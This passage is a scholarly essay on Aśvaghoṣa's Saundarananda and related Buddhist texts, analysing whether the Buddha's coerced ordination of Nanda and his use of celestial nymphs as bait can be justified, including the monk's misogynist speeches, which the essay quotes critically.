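Nanda gives three answers in under twenty verses, and they respond to different things. He says "So be it!" after a sermon about death, pleasure and peace of mind in which the Buddha never mentions ordination, so he has agreed only to good advice. When Ānanda is about to make him a monk, Nanda plainly refuses. This is the only time he responds to the proposal directly and in his own terms.

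The last answer has more in its favor. By then Nanda knows what the Buddha wants, he has heard reasons, and nobody has threatened him. In Cross's translation, Aśvaghoṣa later calls him a man who has "knowingly gone forth" (8.9), though the Sanskrit word translated as "knowingly" may mean only that he was educated.

But Nanda says only that he will do as he is told, not that he wants to or thinks it right. He is speaking to a revered teacher who is also his elder brother, in a monastery he reached only because the Buddha blocked his way home. He has already refused once and got a second lecture for it. He then has to be led away writhing. Aśvaghoṣa removes most of the remaining doubt in the opening verse of *Canto 7*, where Nanda wears the monk's robe with his body but not with his mind (7.1).

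Nanda submitted, but "consented" would be too strong a word. The translators differ in how openly they convey this. E. H. Johnston, who edited the poem in 1928, called canto 5 "The Initiation of Nanda", while Covill calls it "Nanda is Made to Ordain". The Sanskrit title, *pravrājana*, means causing someone to go forth and can also mean banishment, but Buddhists used the same verb for ordinary ordinations, so the title is weak evidence of coercion. The publisher of Covill's translation concedes on the cover that the Buddha's tactics risk "the imputation of a forced and dishonest conversion".

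The Buddha forces Nanda into the order, but the charge is less serious because Nanda remains at least physically able to leave. Two cantos later, he is planning to do so. Whether this freedom is enough depends on the conditions one sets for justified paternalism.

### Sundarī's loss

Nobody asks Sundarī anything. The Buddha speaks of her only as the love that Nanda should give up. The nurse and the doctor don't have to consider a third person, because no one else is attached to the soil or the disease.

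Aśvaghoṣa devotes all of Canto 6 to her. She leans out of a window to watch the gate, and her sighs dry the paint on her face (6.4), which means the time by which Nanda promised to return has passed. She hears feet on the stairs and runs towards them, but it is one of her women. She concludes that he has found someone else. She says that he used to cherish promises but has now broken one, and that his devotion to the Buddha must have been an excuse to get away from her (6.13–17). She ends by saying that a woman who wants to avoid such grief should never trust a man (6.19).

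She is wrong about Nanda. The Buddha's intervention has taken away her husband and, until someone tells her otherwise, her belief that he loved her. It has also made Nanda break his word without a chance to explain.

A servant eventually tells Sundarī that Nanda wanted to stay with her and that, so people say, his brother made him a monk while tears ran down Nanda's face (6.23). She screams and collapses. She throws her jewels in all directions, clasps the mirror Nanda had held for her and rubs the paint off her cheeks (6.28–29). Later she scratches her face and tears her clothes (6.34).

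Two women try to console Sundarī. The elder says that wives of the Sakyan clan take readily to chastity when their husbands leave for the religious life. She says Sundarī would be right to weep if Nanda had left her for another woman or met with a disaster, but he is well and happily following the Buddha's teaching (6.39–43). Sundarī has just heard that he is not following it happily, and the elder's words do not help. A closer friend tells her that Nanda cannot live without her and will soon be back. The friend asks what would be wrong with his taking off the robe, since he put it on unwillingly (6.45–48). Sundarī grows calmer.

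Cross compares the friend to the Buddha because her words do some good even though they are not strictly accurate. This is an attractive reading of the poem, and it fits what the Buddha will do with the nymphs, but it is less reassuring as a defence of him. Nanda will never come back to Sundarī as a husband, so the friend has eased her grief with a false hope that will later disappoint her.

It is hard to judge how far Aśvaghoṣa sympathises with her. He describes her suffering at length and gives her good reasons for it, but he also attributes her suspicions to "a woman's nature" and says she failed to see that her husband had taken refuge in the Buddha's teaching (6.12). Someone chose to part the couple that morning, though a Buddhist could add that death would have parted them eventually, as the Buddha tells Nanda in his first sermon. Aśvaghoṣa evidently thought his readers should see what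 the separation did to her.

### Nanda's case for going home

Nanda's lament fills canto 7. He sighs like a newly captured elephant and sees Sundarī in every creeper and flowering tree. He keeps remembering the clouded mirror and her request that he come back before the paint dried (7.18–19). The other monks around him meditate calmly, and he supposes that no lover is pulling at their hearts.

Nanda agrees with the Buddha that he is ill-equipped for liberation. He says that the bond of love gives way only to wisdom and toughness, and that he has neither. Because he is sensual by nature and yet has the Buddha for his teacher, he feels stuck inside a moving wheel (7.15–16). He takes his unfitness as a reason to leave, although the Buddha had taken it as a reason to hold on to him.

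Nanda then lists gods, kings and sages whom desire overcame (7.24–45). They include Indra and a royal ascetic who spent ten years with a nymph and thought it was a single day. Nanda says that if they could not resist, he has no chance. The argument is poor because other people's failures don't show that he must fail, and some of his examples ended in madness or death.

Nanda's other argument, a much better one, is that a man who carries the begging bowl while his mind is elsewhere is neither a householder nor a monk. Such a man is like a lamp in a picture, he says, there and yet not there (7.48–49). Nanda had thought it improper for a nobleman to discard the robe after taking it, but several famous kings left their hermitages and took up their crowns again (7.50–51). He decides to go home as soon as the Buddha leaves to collect alms.

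Cross calls these thoughts defeatist, and many of them are. But Nanda also describes his own character accurately, raises an objection to his plan and answers it, and refuses to pretend to be something he is not. This is strong evidence against comparing him to an infant. Only his timing is childish, since he plans to slip out while his brother is away.

### A fellow monk argues with him

Another monk finds Nanda in tears and asks what is wrong. Nanda says that without Sundarī he takes no joy in the practice and wants to go home (8.12–13). The monk compares him to a bird that wants to fly into a cage after a kind person has freed it from a net, and to a dog returning to its vomit (8.16, 8.21). The bird's cage represents Nanda's home, whereas Aśvaghoṣa has just compared Nanda in the monastery to a captive elephant.

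The monk's speech, in Canto 8, is mostly an attack on women. He compares them to poisonous creepers and to caves with snakes in them (8.31). He says they have honey in their speech and venom in their hearts (8.35), and that they attack men indiscriminately, like crocodiles in a river (8.37). He calls their bodies foul and says Sundarī would not look beautiful unwashed and with her nails untrimmed (8.47–51). He even says that women who burn themselves on their husbands' funeral pyres are incapable of real affection (8.42). If dying with her husband is no evidence that a woman loved him, nothing could be, so the monk's opinion does not depend on anything women do.

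The monk finishes by appealing to Nanda's honour, saying that an educated, well-born man should not break the "contract" he has entered (8.56). The Sanskrit word, *niyama*, is closer to a vow or a discipline. Either way, the monk treats the ordination as something Nanda freely took on, although he was ordained against his will.

Readers disagree about whether Aśvaghoṣa endorses this. Johnston called the canto "Woman the Obstacle", while Covill's title, "The Attack on Women", leaves the question open. Cross thinks the whole speech is satire and that Aśvaghoṣa is ridiculing the monk, a self-satisfied preacher, for his views on women. Cross repeats the claim in his introduction to *Canto 4* of the *Buddhacarita*, Aśvaghoṣa's life of the Buddha, but warns against taking the poet for a feminist.

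The poem gives Cross some support. The monk says that women never remember affection (8.38), though two cantos earlier Sundarī was hugging her husband's mirror. His speech also fails completely. But Cross looks for hidden ironies in almost every verse, and here the plain text is against him. Aśvaghoṣa says that the monk spoke "fine words" out of a wish to help (8.22). He calls the advice salutary and blames its failure on the darkness in Nanda's mind (9.2–3). Aśvaghoṣa probably thought contempt for women was an acceptable medicine for monks but the wrong one for Nanda. If so, he shared some of the prejudice but observed people too well to write a Sundarī who confirmed it.

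Nanda does not hear any of this because he is thinking about his wife. In Canto 9 the monk turns to Nanda's pride in his strength, looks and youth. He says the body is weaker than an unbaked clay pot and needs constant food, warmth and rest to keep going (9.9–15). Legendary heroes lost their strength, and youth, unlike the moon, does not return (9.17–28). What people call happiness is only a period of slight suffering (9.40), and indulging desire makes it grow (9.43). This speech is more serious and contains no abuse of women, and much of it is standard Buddhist teaching.

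The second speech fails too. Nanda finds no comfort in it and is like an elephant in rut (9.50). This may be partly because the monk doesn't address Nanda's complaint. He had said that he missed Sundarī, but he has heard one speech about women in general and another about his own vanity.

The Buddha had already used several of the same arguments. His two sermons in canto 5 and the monk's two speeches come to over a hundred verses, yet Nanda still intends to go home. The monk gives up and reports to the Buddha (9.51), who takes Nanda to heaven. Aśvaghoṣa can therefore present the nymphs as something the Buddha tried only after argument had failed. He cannot present the ordination that way, because the Buddha handed Nanda the bowl and blocked the road before giving him any reason.

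## Aśvaghoṣa's poem: a stronger desire is raised and then removed

After the monk's lectures fail, the Buddha sends for Nanda, who hangs his head and says he means to go home (10.1–2). The Buddha takes him by the hand, flies up with him and, instead of lecturing him again, gives him a stronger passion than the one he had. The Buddha teaches Nanda how to end passion altogether only after Ānanda has talked him out of this new one. The Udāna runs these steps together, but Aśvaghoṣa gives each at least one canto of its own, which makes it easier to see what the nymphs contribute.

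### The monkey and the nymphs

In *Canto 10* of Cross's translation, the Buddha and Nanda first land on a Himalayan peak, where a red-faced, one-eyed female monkey lags behind a passing troop. The Buddha asks Nanda which is lovelier "in beauty and in manner", this monkey or the person he longs for (10.15–16). Nanda smiles and asks how anyone could compare the Buddha's sister-in-law, that most excellent of women, with a monkey that torments trees (10.17).

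Unlike in the Udāna, the Buddha brings up the monkey himself, before Nanda knows that a second comparison is coming. Nanda loyally commits himself to ranking Sundarī far above the monkey. The Buddha then takes hold of him again, with what Cross translates as "a slightly unconventional means" in mind (10.18). The Sanskrit, *hetv-antara*, means only "a different means".

In Indra's heaven the trees bear robes, earrings and musical instruments as fruit (10.22–25). Nobody there grows old or tired, and Nanda decides, before he has paid any attention to the nymphs, that the human world is like a cremation ground (10.32–33). Then the nymphs surround him. They are always young, devoted to love and available to anyone with enough merit (10.34–35). He trembles, and wants them so badly that he cannot keep still (10.39–41). The Clay Sanskrit Library, which published Covill's translation, describes him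 as "forced to confront" the nymphs. This is fair, because the Buddha doesn't ask Nanda whether he wants to go or tell him why they are going.

The Buddha asks Nanda whether he thinks more of these women, with their beauty and fine qualities, or of the one on whom his mind was set (10.48). Nanda answers that Sundarī is to the nymphs as the one-eyed monkey is to Sundarī (10.50). When he used to look at his wife, he had no interest in other women, but now that he has seen the nymphs, he has no interest in her (10.51).

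Both of the Buddha's questions are about looks and manner, and Nanda answers on those terms. In the monastery he had missed more particular things, such as the clouded mirror and Sundarī's request that he hurry back. A more beautiful woman could not replace these, but the Buddha doesn't ask about them, and Nanda, staring at the nymphs, doesn't mention them. Aśvaghoṣa might answer that a love which disappears this quickly was never more than an attraction to beauty, but that would be hard to square with how convincing he made the marriage.

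### Fighting passion with passion

Before the Buddha asks his second question, Aśvaghoṣa explains the treatment. A man washing dirty clothes adds soda ash, which makes them dirtier, to get the dirt out. The Buddha stirred up the dust of passion in Nanda for the same reason (10.42). A healer tries to aggravate a fault in the body before drawing it out, and so the Buddha brought on a greater passion to kill the passion Nanda had (10.43). The word for "fault", *doṣa*, can mean a disorder of the body's humours or a moral failing. A few verses later, Aśvaghoṣa says the Buddha wished to fight "passion with passion" (10.47).

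His next argument is that the nymphs' beauty overwhelms that of human women, as the rising sun puts out the light of a lamp (10.44). A loud noise drowns out a faint one and severe pain kills mild pain, so every great stimulus tends to destroy a small one (10.45).

These arguments imply different results. Soda ash washes out along with the dirt, so on that comparison Nanda should lose the greater passion as well as the smaller one. By the rule about stimuli, he should lose only the smaller one. The rule offers no way to stop wanting the nymphs, so Uṇṇābha's objection applies to it.

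The examples also don't fully support the rule. A lamp keeps burning in sunlight, and a faint noise can be heard again as soon as the loud one stops. If Nanda's love for Sundarī is like the faint noise, it should return when he loses interest in the nymphs.

The washing comparison is better, but Aśvaghoṣa doesn't mention rinsing in these verses. Soda ash left in the cloth is itself dirt, so someone has to rinse it out. The rest of the poem is largely about the equivalent step, removing the desire for the nymphs.

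Aśvaghoṣa says that Nanda could endure the sight of the nymphs only through the Buddha's power, because their splendour would burn up the mind of a weak man not yet free of passion (10.46). Without this protection, the treatment would presumably have destroyed Nanda. Aśvaghoṣa doesn't explain what the protection consists of or how an ordinary teacher could provide it. Even when protected, Nanda says he is now on fire, whereas a mild passion used to warm him (10.52).

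### The price and the guarantee

Nanda begs the Buddha to pour "the water of your voice" on him before he burns, and says that he will die otherwise. He says that the snake of love has bitten him in the heart and that the Buddha, as the great healer, must give him the antidote (10.53–55). In the monastery Nanda had not explicitly asked for treatment. He does so now, but he is driven to it by an illness that the Buddha has just made much worse.

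Nanda has asked for an antidote, and the Buddha replies that if he wants these women he must pay for them with the utmost austerity (10.59). The Sanskrit word for the price, *śulka*, can also mean a bride-price. Only the practice of dharma, the Buddha's teaching and the conduct that goes with it, will win the nymphs; force, service, gifts and good looks will not (10.60). On earth a man who exerts himself may or may not get the woman he wants, but here the result is certain (10.62). The Buddha then personally guarantees that Nanda will be united with the nymphs if he keeps firmly to his vow (10.63).

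Aśvaghoṣa has the Buddha state the condition that Nanda stated in the Udāna, so the Buddha now openly offers the nymphs as a reward for staying.

The Buddha also tells Nanda that heaven is the fruit of a person's own good action and that nobody else confers it (10.61). So the Buddha is guaranteeing only that good conduct will have its usual effect, which most of Aśvaghoṣa's audience already believed. This makes the guarantee easier to defend as true. Cross goes further in his notes to *Canto 10* and suggests a hidden meaning, that Nanda will merely live in harmony with the nymphs. The verb allows this reading, but Nanda has made it obvious what he wants from them, and the Buddha knows how he will understand the offer.

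The Buddha promises "ageless women" (10.61). He doesn't add that the man who wins them will one day die and leave them.

### Obedient and no freer

Back on earth, in Canto 11, Nanda ties his mind to "a tethering post of restraint" (11.1). When someone mentions his wife, he shows neither excitement nor distress and seems free of passion (11.7). The Buddha has achieved his first aim, which was to end Nanda's longing for her.

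Nanda keeps the nymphs in his heart and goes through the practice without any taste for it (11.2). Aśvaghoṣa remarks that the objects of Nanda's senses have themselves brought his senses under control (11.3). A reward can thus discipline someone who still wants it. Aśvaghoṣa compares restraint and desire to water and fire, which together smother Nanda and dry him out (11.5). Once handsome, he has become extremely ugly from pining for the nymphs and from the long restraint (11.6).

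As the rule about great and small stimuli predicted, Nanda's passion for the nymphs has displaced his weaker passion for Sundarī. Anyone who judged him by his behaviour alone would think him cured, but the stronger passion is still there. In some ways he is worse off, because he could have walked home to Sundarī but must wait until his next life for the nymphs.

### Ānanda speaks plainly

Ānanda, who had cut off the weeping Nanda's hair, begins by congratulating him and says that such self-control in such a sensual man must have a powerful cause (11.9–10). He asks permission to raise one doubt about it (11.14). He warns that good advice is often disagreeable, and that advice both good and agreeable is as rare as medicine that is both sweet and effective (11.15–16). He says he is speaking out of affection and has no right to be indifferent (11.18). Finally, he asks whether Nanda is practising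 to earn nymphs as his wages, as people say, or whether this is somebody's joke (11.19).

Ānanda's word for a hired man, *bhṛtaka*, is the Sanskrit form of *bhataka*, the insult Nanda's companions use in the Udāna. Aśvaghoṣa keeps the gossip in the background and has only Ānanda, a friend, use the word and ask Nanda whether it is fair. Aśvaghoṣa doesn't say that the Buddha sent Ānanda, so readers can only infer that the Buddha planned this, as in the Udāna.

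Nanda sighs and his face drops, and Ānanda sees the answer in his expression (11.21–23). Ānanda says he feels both pity and an urge to laugh. He compares Nanda to a man who carries a heavy rock on his shoulder so that he will have something to sit on (11.24). Nanda is abstaining for the sake of not abstaining, as a ram backs away in order to charge (11.25). He treats the practice as merchants treat goods, which they buy only to sell at a profit (11.26). Nanda's body keeps the vow while his heart burns, and Ānanda asks what sort of holy life that is (11.30).

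Ānanda objects that Nanda hopes to satisfy through the holy life the very desire it exists to end, though he doesn't accuse Nanda of breaking any rule. Bad motives don't always spoil good conduct. A merchant who deals honestly for the sake of profit still gives his customers honest weight. But when a practice is meant to change what a person wants, someone who takes it up to get more of what he already wants is working against its purpose, however strictly he behaves.

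Ānanda then argues that the nymphs would disappoint Nanda even if he got them. Nanda has already won and lost nymphs a hundred times in past lives, and Ānanda asks why he still longs for them (11.31). The things people desire don't satisfy desire, just as brushwood doesn't satisfy a fire (11.32). If Nanda wants to enjoy himself, he should turn his mind inward to find a pleasure that has no equal and needs no music, women or ornaments (11.34–35). Cross points out in his introduction to *Canto 11* that the monk who lectured Nanda earlier had offered him nothing of this kind. Like the Buddha, Ānanda offers a greater pleasure in place of a lesser one, but Nanda can have this one anywhere, and alone.

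The longest part of the speech is about falling from heaven, a danger Nanda overlooks like a man who sees honey and fails to notice the precipice (11.29). King Śibi, who gave his own flesh to a hawk out of love for living creatures, reached heaven and fell from it (11.42). So did Māndhātṛ, who had shared Indra's throne, and hundreds of Indras have fallen too (11.43, 11.48). When a god's time is nearly up, his garlands wither and he begins to sweat (11.52). The pain of the fall outweighs all the pleasure that came before it (11.54), and he may be reborn as an animal or in hell (11.40).

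Near the end, Ānanda compares a person in heaven to a prisoner out on bail, who enjoys the comforts of home until his time is up and he must go back (11.60). The word for the person who stands bail is *pratibhū*, which the Buddha also used when he made himself the guarantor of Nanda's entry into heaven (10.63). Aśvaghoṣa surely meant his audience to notice the repetition.

### Why Nanda listens this time

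The Buddha could have told Nanda all of this while they were in heaven, but he showed him the nymphs without mentioning that those who reach heaven eventually fall from it. Aśvaghoṣa explains the Buddha's purpose to readers but never has the Buddha explain it to Nanda. Ānanda, by contrast, asks permission to speak, says what he suspects and gives reasons that Nanda can think over. But the Buddha's sermons and the monk's lectures had already failed to reconcile Nanda to the monastery by argument, so Ānanda's openness cannot fully explain why he succeeds.

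Aśvaghoṣa gives his own explanation in Canto 12. Nanda was still intent on love and did not care about ridicule, but he could not shrug off Ānanda's words because a cause (*hetu*) had ripened in him (12.3). Aśvaghoṣa doesn't say what the cause was. Cross translates *hetu* as "stimulus" in the rule about great and small, so Aśvaghoṣa may mean the passion that the nymphs aroused, but he could equally mean the discipline that Nanda had kept up for their sake. The next verse is more definite. Nanda, unquestioning by nature, had assumed that heaven lasts for ever, and he was violently shocked to learn that it doesn't (12.4).

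Nanda's desire for the nymphs was easier to argue against than his love for Sundarī. He had never loved her because he thought that she would last for ever, and disparaging women in general did not change his memories of one woman. His desire for the nymphs was closer to a calculation that he would suffer now and enjoy himself without end later, and it no longer made sense once Ānanda showed him that the enjoyment would end. Nanda had also been able to say openly that he missed his wife, but he could not answer when Ānanda asked about the nymphs.

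If the monk had talked Nanda out of loving Sundarī, Nanda might simply have wished for someone better. Ānanda argues against the greatest pleasure Nanda has ever seen, and Nanda has already told the Buddha, in answer to his question, that his wife ranks far below the nymphs. If the nymphs are not worth having, nothing lower on the scale can be. Nanda draws this conclusion himself when he says that life among neither mortals nor gods appeals to him now (12.14). This is also why his love for Sundarī doesn't return the way a faint noise does after a loud one stops.

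This is the poem's best case for the nymphs, but it isn't conclusive, because the speaker and his approach have changed too. The monk insulted women and preached at a man who wasn't listening, while Ānanda is a tactful friend who finds out what Nanda wants and speaks to that. Ānanda might have got through to Nanda earlier, without any nymphs, by sitting down and talking to him about Sundarī, but nobody in the poem tries this.

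### Nanda gives the guarantee back

Ānanda's words make Nanda deeply ashamed. His high spirits vanish, and his mind no longer keeps to the practice (12.1–2). He had stayed for the nymphs, so when he stops wanting them he has, for the moment, no reason to stay. The same can happen with any borrowed motive, that is, a lesser reason that keeps someone at a practice until he can value it for itself.

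Shocked, Nanda drops the nymphs as he had earlier dropped his wife (12.7), and Aśvaghoṣa compares him to a sick man who gives up something sweet that was bad for him (12.6). In tears, Nanda tells the Buddha that he has no need of the nymphs and gives up the guarantee (12.13). He asks for the teaching that ends all suffering (12.16–17).

In the Udāna, Nanda may have begun his retreat still hoping for nymphs. Aśvaghoṣa removes that possibility by putting the release before the training. Nanda still has passion in him, though he looks like a man without it (12.8), and his mind is unsteady (12.10). But he now asks for the training, knows what it is for and has no heavenly reward to gain by it. This is much closer to consent than anything he said at his ordination, though a critic could still object that his choice depends on preferences the Buddha has changed.

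The Buddha is delighted, and compares the change in Nanda to the smoke that rises from a firestick before the flame (12.19). Nanda still has a wish, now for dharma, and the Buddha tells him to nurture it because wishing is the cause of everything (12.31). The word for "wish" is *chanda*, as in Ānanda's answer to Uṇṇābha.

The Buddha also praises *śraddhā*, which Johnston translated as "faith" and Cross as "confidence". He says that a man digs for water only if he needs it and trusts that there is some under the ground, and that a farmer sows only if he trusts the soil (12.33–35). Cross insists in *Canto 12* that *śraddhā* has nothing to do with religious belief. The examples partly support him, since a man who digs soon finds out whether he was right. But until then he relies on something he cannot see, and the Buddha says that *śraddhā* becomes firm only after a person has seen or heard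 the truth (12.43). Nanda had also trusted the Buddha about the nymphs, and he learned what the Buddha had left out only when Ānanda told him.

### Remedies for different temperaments

The training begins with good conduct in canto 13 and reaches the calming of the mind by canto 15. In canto 16 the Buddha explains the four noble truths of suffering, its cause in thirst, its ending and the path that ends it. He compares them to an illness, its cause, good health and the remedy (16.41).

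He also gives much advice about timing and method. A man who milks a cow before her calf is born gets no milk, nor does one who pulls at her horn (16.50). A goldsmith must know when to blow on the fire, when to douse the gold and when to leave it alone, because doing any of these at the wrong moment will spoil the work (16.65–66).

The right method depends on the person. Someone excited by passion should contemplate something unpleasant, which Buddhists usually take to mean the repulsiveness of the human body. He should not cultivate loving-kindness, which stupefies him much as oil harms a patient with too much phlegm (16.59–60). An angry person needs loving-kindness, and contemplating the unpleasant makes him worse (16.61–62). Both methods confuse a deluded person further, so he should reflect on causes instead (16.63–64).

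By these rules the Buddha gave Nanda the wrong treatment, because Nanda is clearly the passionate type and the Buddha showed him beautiful celestial nymphs. Cross answers in a note to Canto 16 that each person has to find out what works for him. He says the Buddha saw that repulsive thoughts about women would not work for Nanda. This is plausible, because the monk had already tried them on him. The Buddha also advises anyone whose first method fails to try a second (16.70).

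The Buddha comes closest to describing his use of the nymphs when he says that a skilled man can use one sharp point to remove a deep splinter, and that a person can likewise use a different stimulus to dispose of a bad one (16.72). However, he is advising a meditator who is working on his own thoughts. The meditator knows what he is doing and why, and he presumably replaces a bad thought with a better one. In heaven, the Buddha chose the replacement for Nanda, and it was a stronger desire of the same kind.

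Aśvaghoṣa never reconciles the healer who aggravates an illness with the doctor who treats it by its opposite. The two methods may belong to different stages of one cure, and the way Nanda finally gets rid of his passion supports this reading.

### What finally frees him

In Canto 17, Nanda goes into the forest and sits cross-legged under a tree beside a quiet stream. A remnant of desire arises from old habit and disturbs his mind like lightning striking water (17.7). He drives it off and examines his body, which he finds to be impure, impermanent and without an owner (17.16). When he is about halfway to becoming an arahat, he destroys the little passion that remains with "the darts of unpleasantness" (17.38).

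Nanda overcomes the last of his passion with the ordinary remedy for a passionate man, which the monk had urged on him without success. The monk had used it to try to make him despise women, whereas Nanda chooses to apply it himself, and to the human body in general. At most, the nymphs made him willing to do this.

He then passes through four stages of meditation. The first gives him the relief of an overheated man diving into water, but he notices that his thoughts disturb it, so he lets them go (17.43–44). The second brings a joy more intense than any he has known, and he finds a fault in that too (17.48–49). In the third he reaches the highest possible ease, but he gives it up because even ease keeps the mind moving (17.51–53). The fourth has neither ease nor suffering (17.54–55).

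This resembles what happened in heaven, since at first a greater pleasure displaces a lesser one. But Nanda now inspects each pleasure himself and leaves it when he sees what is wrong with it, whereas he needed Ānanda to tell him what was wrong with the nymphs. The series can also end, because the fourth stage contains no pleasure for a greater one to displace.

Nanda becomes an arahat (17.61). Aśvaghoṣa attributes this both to the Buddha's instruction and to Nanda's own effort (17.62), but Nanda gives nearly all the credit to the Buddha. He says the Buddha used the example of the she-monkey and the women of heaven to lift him out of his slavery to love (17.71). Unlike in the Theragāthā, Nanda names the Buddha's strategies here, so he endorses them in hindsight with a better understanding of what the Buddha did. But Aśvaghoṣa wrote Nanda's words and had already defended the treatment in his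 own voice, so they are not independent evidence that the method works.

### Thanks, and work for others

When Nanda reports his success in canto 18, the Buddha tells him that today he has truly gone forth, because going forth works only in someone who has conquered himself (18.23). Here the Buddha comes close to conceding that Nanda's ordination in canto 5 was in name only. He adds that he had longed from the start to see Nanda settled in the life of a forest beggar (18.33).

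Nanda thanks the Buddha for rescuing him *akāmaḥ*, "unwilling", when he was sunk in the mire of love (18.40). The word can also mean "free of desire", and Aśvaghoṣa probably intended the pun, since he uses *kāma*, "love" or "desire", in the same verse. Nanda says that he would have been lost if the Buddha had not freed him (18.41). He no longer thinks about the nymphs, the gods or "that person", who must be Sundarī (18.43).

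The Buddha then tells Nanda that he has nothing left to do for himself, so he should go and free other people (18.54–57). He predicts that the townspeople will be amazed to hear a man of passion preach liberation (18.58). Nanda's wife, he says, will hear of it, lose her taste for palace life, and begin to talk to women about dispassion too (18.59–60). Aśvaghoṣa says nothing more about what becomes of her.

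Nanda goes into the town and speaks about liberation to people who want to hear about it, without disparaging those who follow a wrong path (18.62). He is an arahat and knows from experience what the nymphs can do, but Aśvaghoṣa does not show him taking anyone to heaven or using tricks.

### Honey in the medicine

In the last two verses, Aśvaghoṣa explains his method. He says he wrote the poem for the sake of peace, not pleasure, and used verse to catch listeners whose minds were on other things. He included material that does not concern liberation because poetry requires it, "like bitter medicine mixed with something sweet" (*madhu*, honey; 18.63). He had noticed that most people are devoted to pleasure and resist liberation, so he used a poem as a pretext. He asks them to take from it what leads to peace and leave the charm, as one extracts gold from dust (18.64).

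The people Aśvaghoṣa describes are much like Nanda in canto 4, and he handles them similarly. He gives them a flirtation over a mirror and a heaven full of dancing women with pearl necklaces bouncing on their breasts (10.36), and then Ānanda explains what is wrong with wanting such things. *Madhu* is also Ānanda's word for the honey that distracts a man from the precipice (11.29). Ānanda says that a medicine both sweet and wholesome is hard to find (11.16), and Aśvaghoṣa evidently thinks his poem is one.

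Comparing the Buddha's method to honey in medicine makes it look slightly better than it was. Honey helps a patient swallow the medicine without affecting the disease, but the Buddha deliberately made Nanda's disease, his desire, worse. Readers also choose to read the poem and can stop. Aśvaghoṣa tells them in the final verse that the poetry was a pretext, although by then it has already had its effect. The Buddha never explains his method to Nanda, either when Nanda gives back the guarantee or when he returns from the forest liberated.

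## How commentators and later versions explained the method

Other Buddhist writers, like Aśvaghoṣa, thought the nymphs needed defending. Covill finds that Buddhists were uncomfortable promising anyone celestial women, and that authors who did so made excuses for it. Nanda's story was the hardest case because the Buddha, who taught people to give up desire, deliberately made Nanda's lust worse.

Covill takes some of her evidence for this discomfort from a story about another monk, Mahākassapa. The Udāna mentions that he turned away five hundred deities but doesn't explain why. Covill thinks they were probably nymphs who had tried to seduce him. Dhammapāla, writing centuries after the Udāna, also identifies them as nymphs but turns them into pious donors. They want to give Mahākassapa alms, and he sends them away because they already have plenty of merit and he would rather help people who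 are badly off. Dhammapāla could not reinterpret Nanda's nymphs this way because the story only works if Nanda desires them, so a commentator had to defend the desire.

### A physician with many treatments

The simplest defence is in the *Milindapañha*. As Covill reports the passage, the Buddha has many ways of freeing people, just as a physician has many treatments, and for Nanda he chose the sight of the five hundred nymphs.

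This explains why the Buddha treated Nanda differently from other pupils, but not why the nymphs were the right treatment. The same explanation would also justify sending Nanda home for a month to tire of the girl, which few Buddhists would have accepted. Ānanda's words to the lovesick nun also suggest that some treatments should not be used, since he allowed a monk to make use of craving and conceit but not of sex.

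Defending the method requires a reason to think that gentler treatments would have failed. The Buddha tries none in the Udāna, but Aśvaghoṣa supplies a reason by having a monk lecture Nanda for two cantos, to no effect, before the Buddha turns to the nymphs.

### The purge

Dhammapāla defends the method more specifically, by comparing it to medical treatment. Covill reports that Dhammapāla, in his commentary on the Udāna, says a physician treating an excess of some humour first makes the symptoms worse so that he can purge them completely. The Buddha likewise aggravated Nanda's lust to purge it with "the medicine of the noble path". In his commentary on the Theragāthā, Dhammapāla compares the nymphs to the oil that a doctor gives a patient to drink before a purge.

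Indian physicians traced much illness to three humours: wind, bile and phlegm. When one of them increases and lodges in the tissues, the patient falls ill. A purgative can expel only what has reached the gut, so the physician first gives the patient oil or ghee to drink, often for several days, to loosen the humour, and then makes him sweat so that it flows back to the gut. The patient may feel worse at this stage, and the physician takes the nausea as a sign that the humour is moving. He gives the purgative only after this.

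On this theory it makes sense to aggravate an illness, because the humour cannot otherwise leave the body. Oil alone cures nothing, and without the purge it would leave the patient sicker. If the nymphs are the oil, Dhammapāla is conceding that they did Nanda no good by themselves.

A modern Burmese life of the Buddha, which draws on the same commentary and is translated in Ancient Buddhist Texts' *Ven. Nanda*, changes the comparison. There the desire for the nymphs is the purgative that clears out Nanda's attachment to the girl, and the noble path is a milder medicine for whatever remains. This fits the next part of the story better, since Nanda does stop pining for the girl. But it is less accurate medically, because a purgative leaves the body along with the disease, whereas Nanda's desire for the nymphs stays in him as a stronger form of the desire he had before.

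Either way, the analogy treats lust as a substance that a body holds in a certain amount, but Buddhists usually compare craving to a fire, which grows when fed. The two cases also differ because the doctor stirs up a humour already in the patient, while the Buddha shows Nanda women he has never seen. A defender could reply that the lust was in Nanda all along, since Buddhist psychology recognises latent tendencies that remain in a person even when he feels no lust, and that the nymphs merely brought Nanda's to the surface. This is a good reply, but it changes the explanation. Nanda would then be helped by seeing how strong his lust is, and he could see that without a guarantee of satisfying it.

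The canon also has a medical comparison in which the patient doesn't get worse first. In AN 10.108, the Buddha says that the purgatives doctors give for illnesses of bile, phlegm and wind sometimes fail. He then offers a "noble purgative" that always works, in which right view purges wrong view, right intention purges wrong intention, and so on. If each fault is treated with its opposite, the treatment for Nanda's lust would have been something like the restraint of the senses for which he later became famous.

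Even without the theory of humours, Dhammapāla's general point that the right treatment can make someone worse for a time is reasonable. Surgery does this too, but a surgeon can explain what the cut is for. The oil had a specific purpose in humoral medicine, and without that theory the analogy doesn't explain why Nanda had to want the nymphs before he could stop wanting anyone. Aśvaghoṣa's plot explains this without relying on medicine. Nanda has ranked his wife below the nymphs, so a good argument against wanting them also applies to wanting her.

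Covill points out that all these comparisons present the Buddha as a well-meaning doctor who is unquestionably wiser than his patient. Anyone who accepts them has already accepted that Nanda was ill and that the Buddha knew best, which are the main points a critic would dispute.

### Heaven as an ordinary first lesson

The Burmese life also contains a better, less familiar defence. It says that the Buddha's sermons usually go from the glories of heaven to the noble path, and that readers should understand the offer of the nymphs in the same way.

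He is referring to the "graduated talk" that the Buddha gives to newcomers in many discourses. The Buddha speaks about generosity, good conduct and heaven, then explains the danger and degradation of sensual pleasures and the benefits of giving them up. When his listener's mind is ready, he teaches the four noble truths. So the Buddha often made heaven sound attractive to people he hoped to lead beyond it, without being accused of corrupting them.

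However, the listener hears about the danger of sensual pleasures in the same talk, whereas with Nanda the Buddha stops at the promise of heaven. In Aśvaghoṣa's poem, Ānanda supplies the missing part by explaining to Nanda that everyone in heaven eventually falls from it. In the Udāna and the Pali commentaries on Nanda's story, nobody tells him this before he becomes an arahat.

The same author says that the Buddha could have shown Nanda heaven from the monastery or sent him there alone, but took him in person to impress him with its magnificence, so that the training would seem worth the trouble. This frankly describes a sales tactic, which makes the omission harder to excuse as an oversight.

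### Bait, and the merchant's donkey

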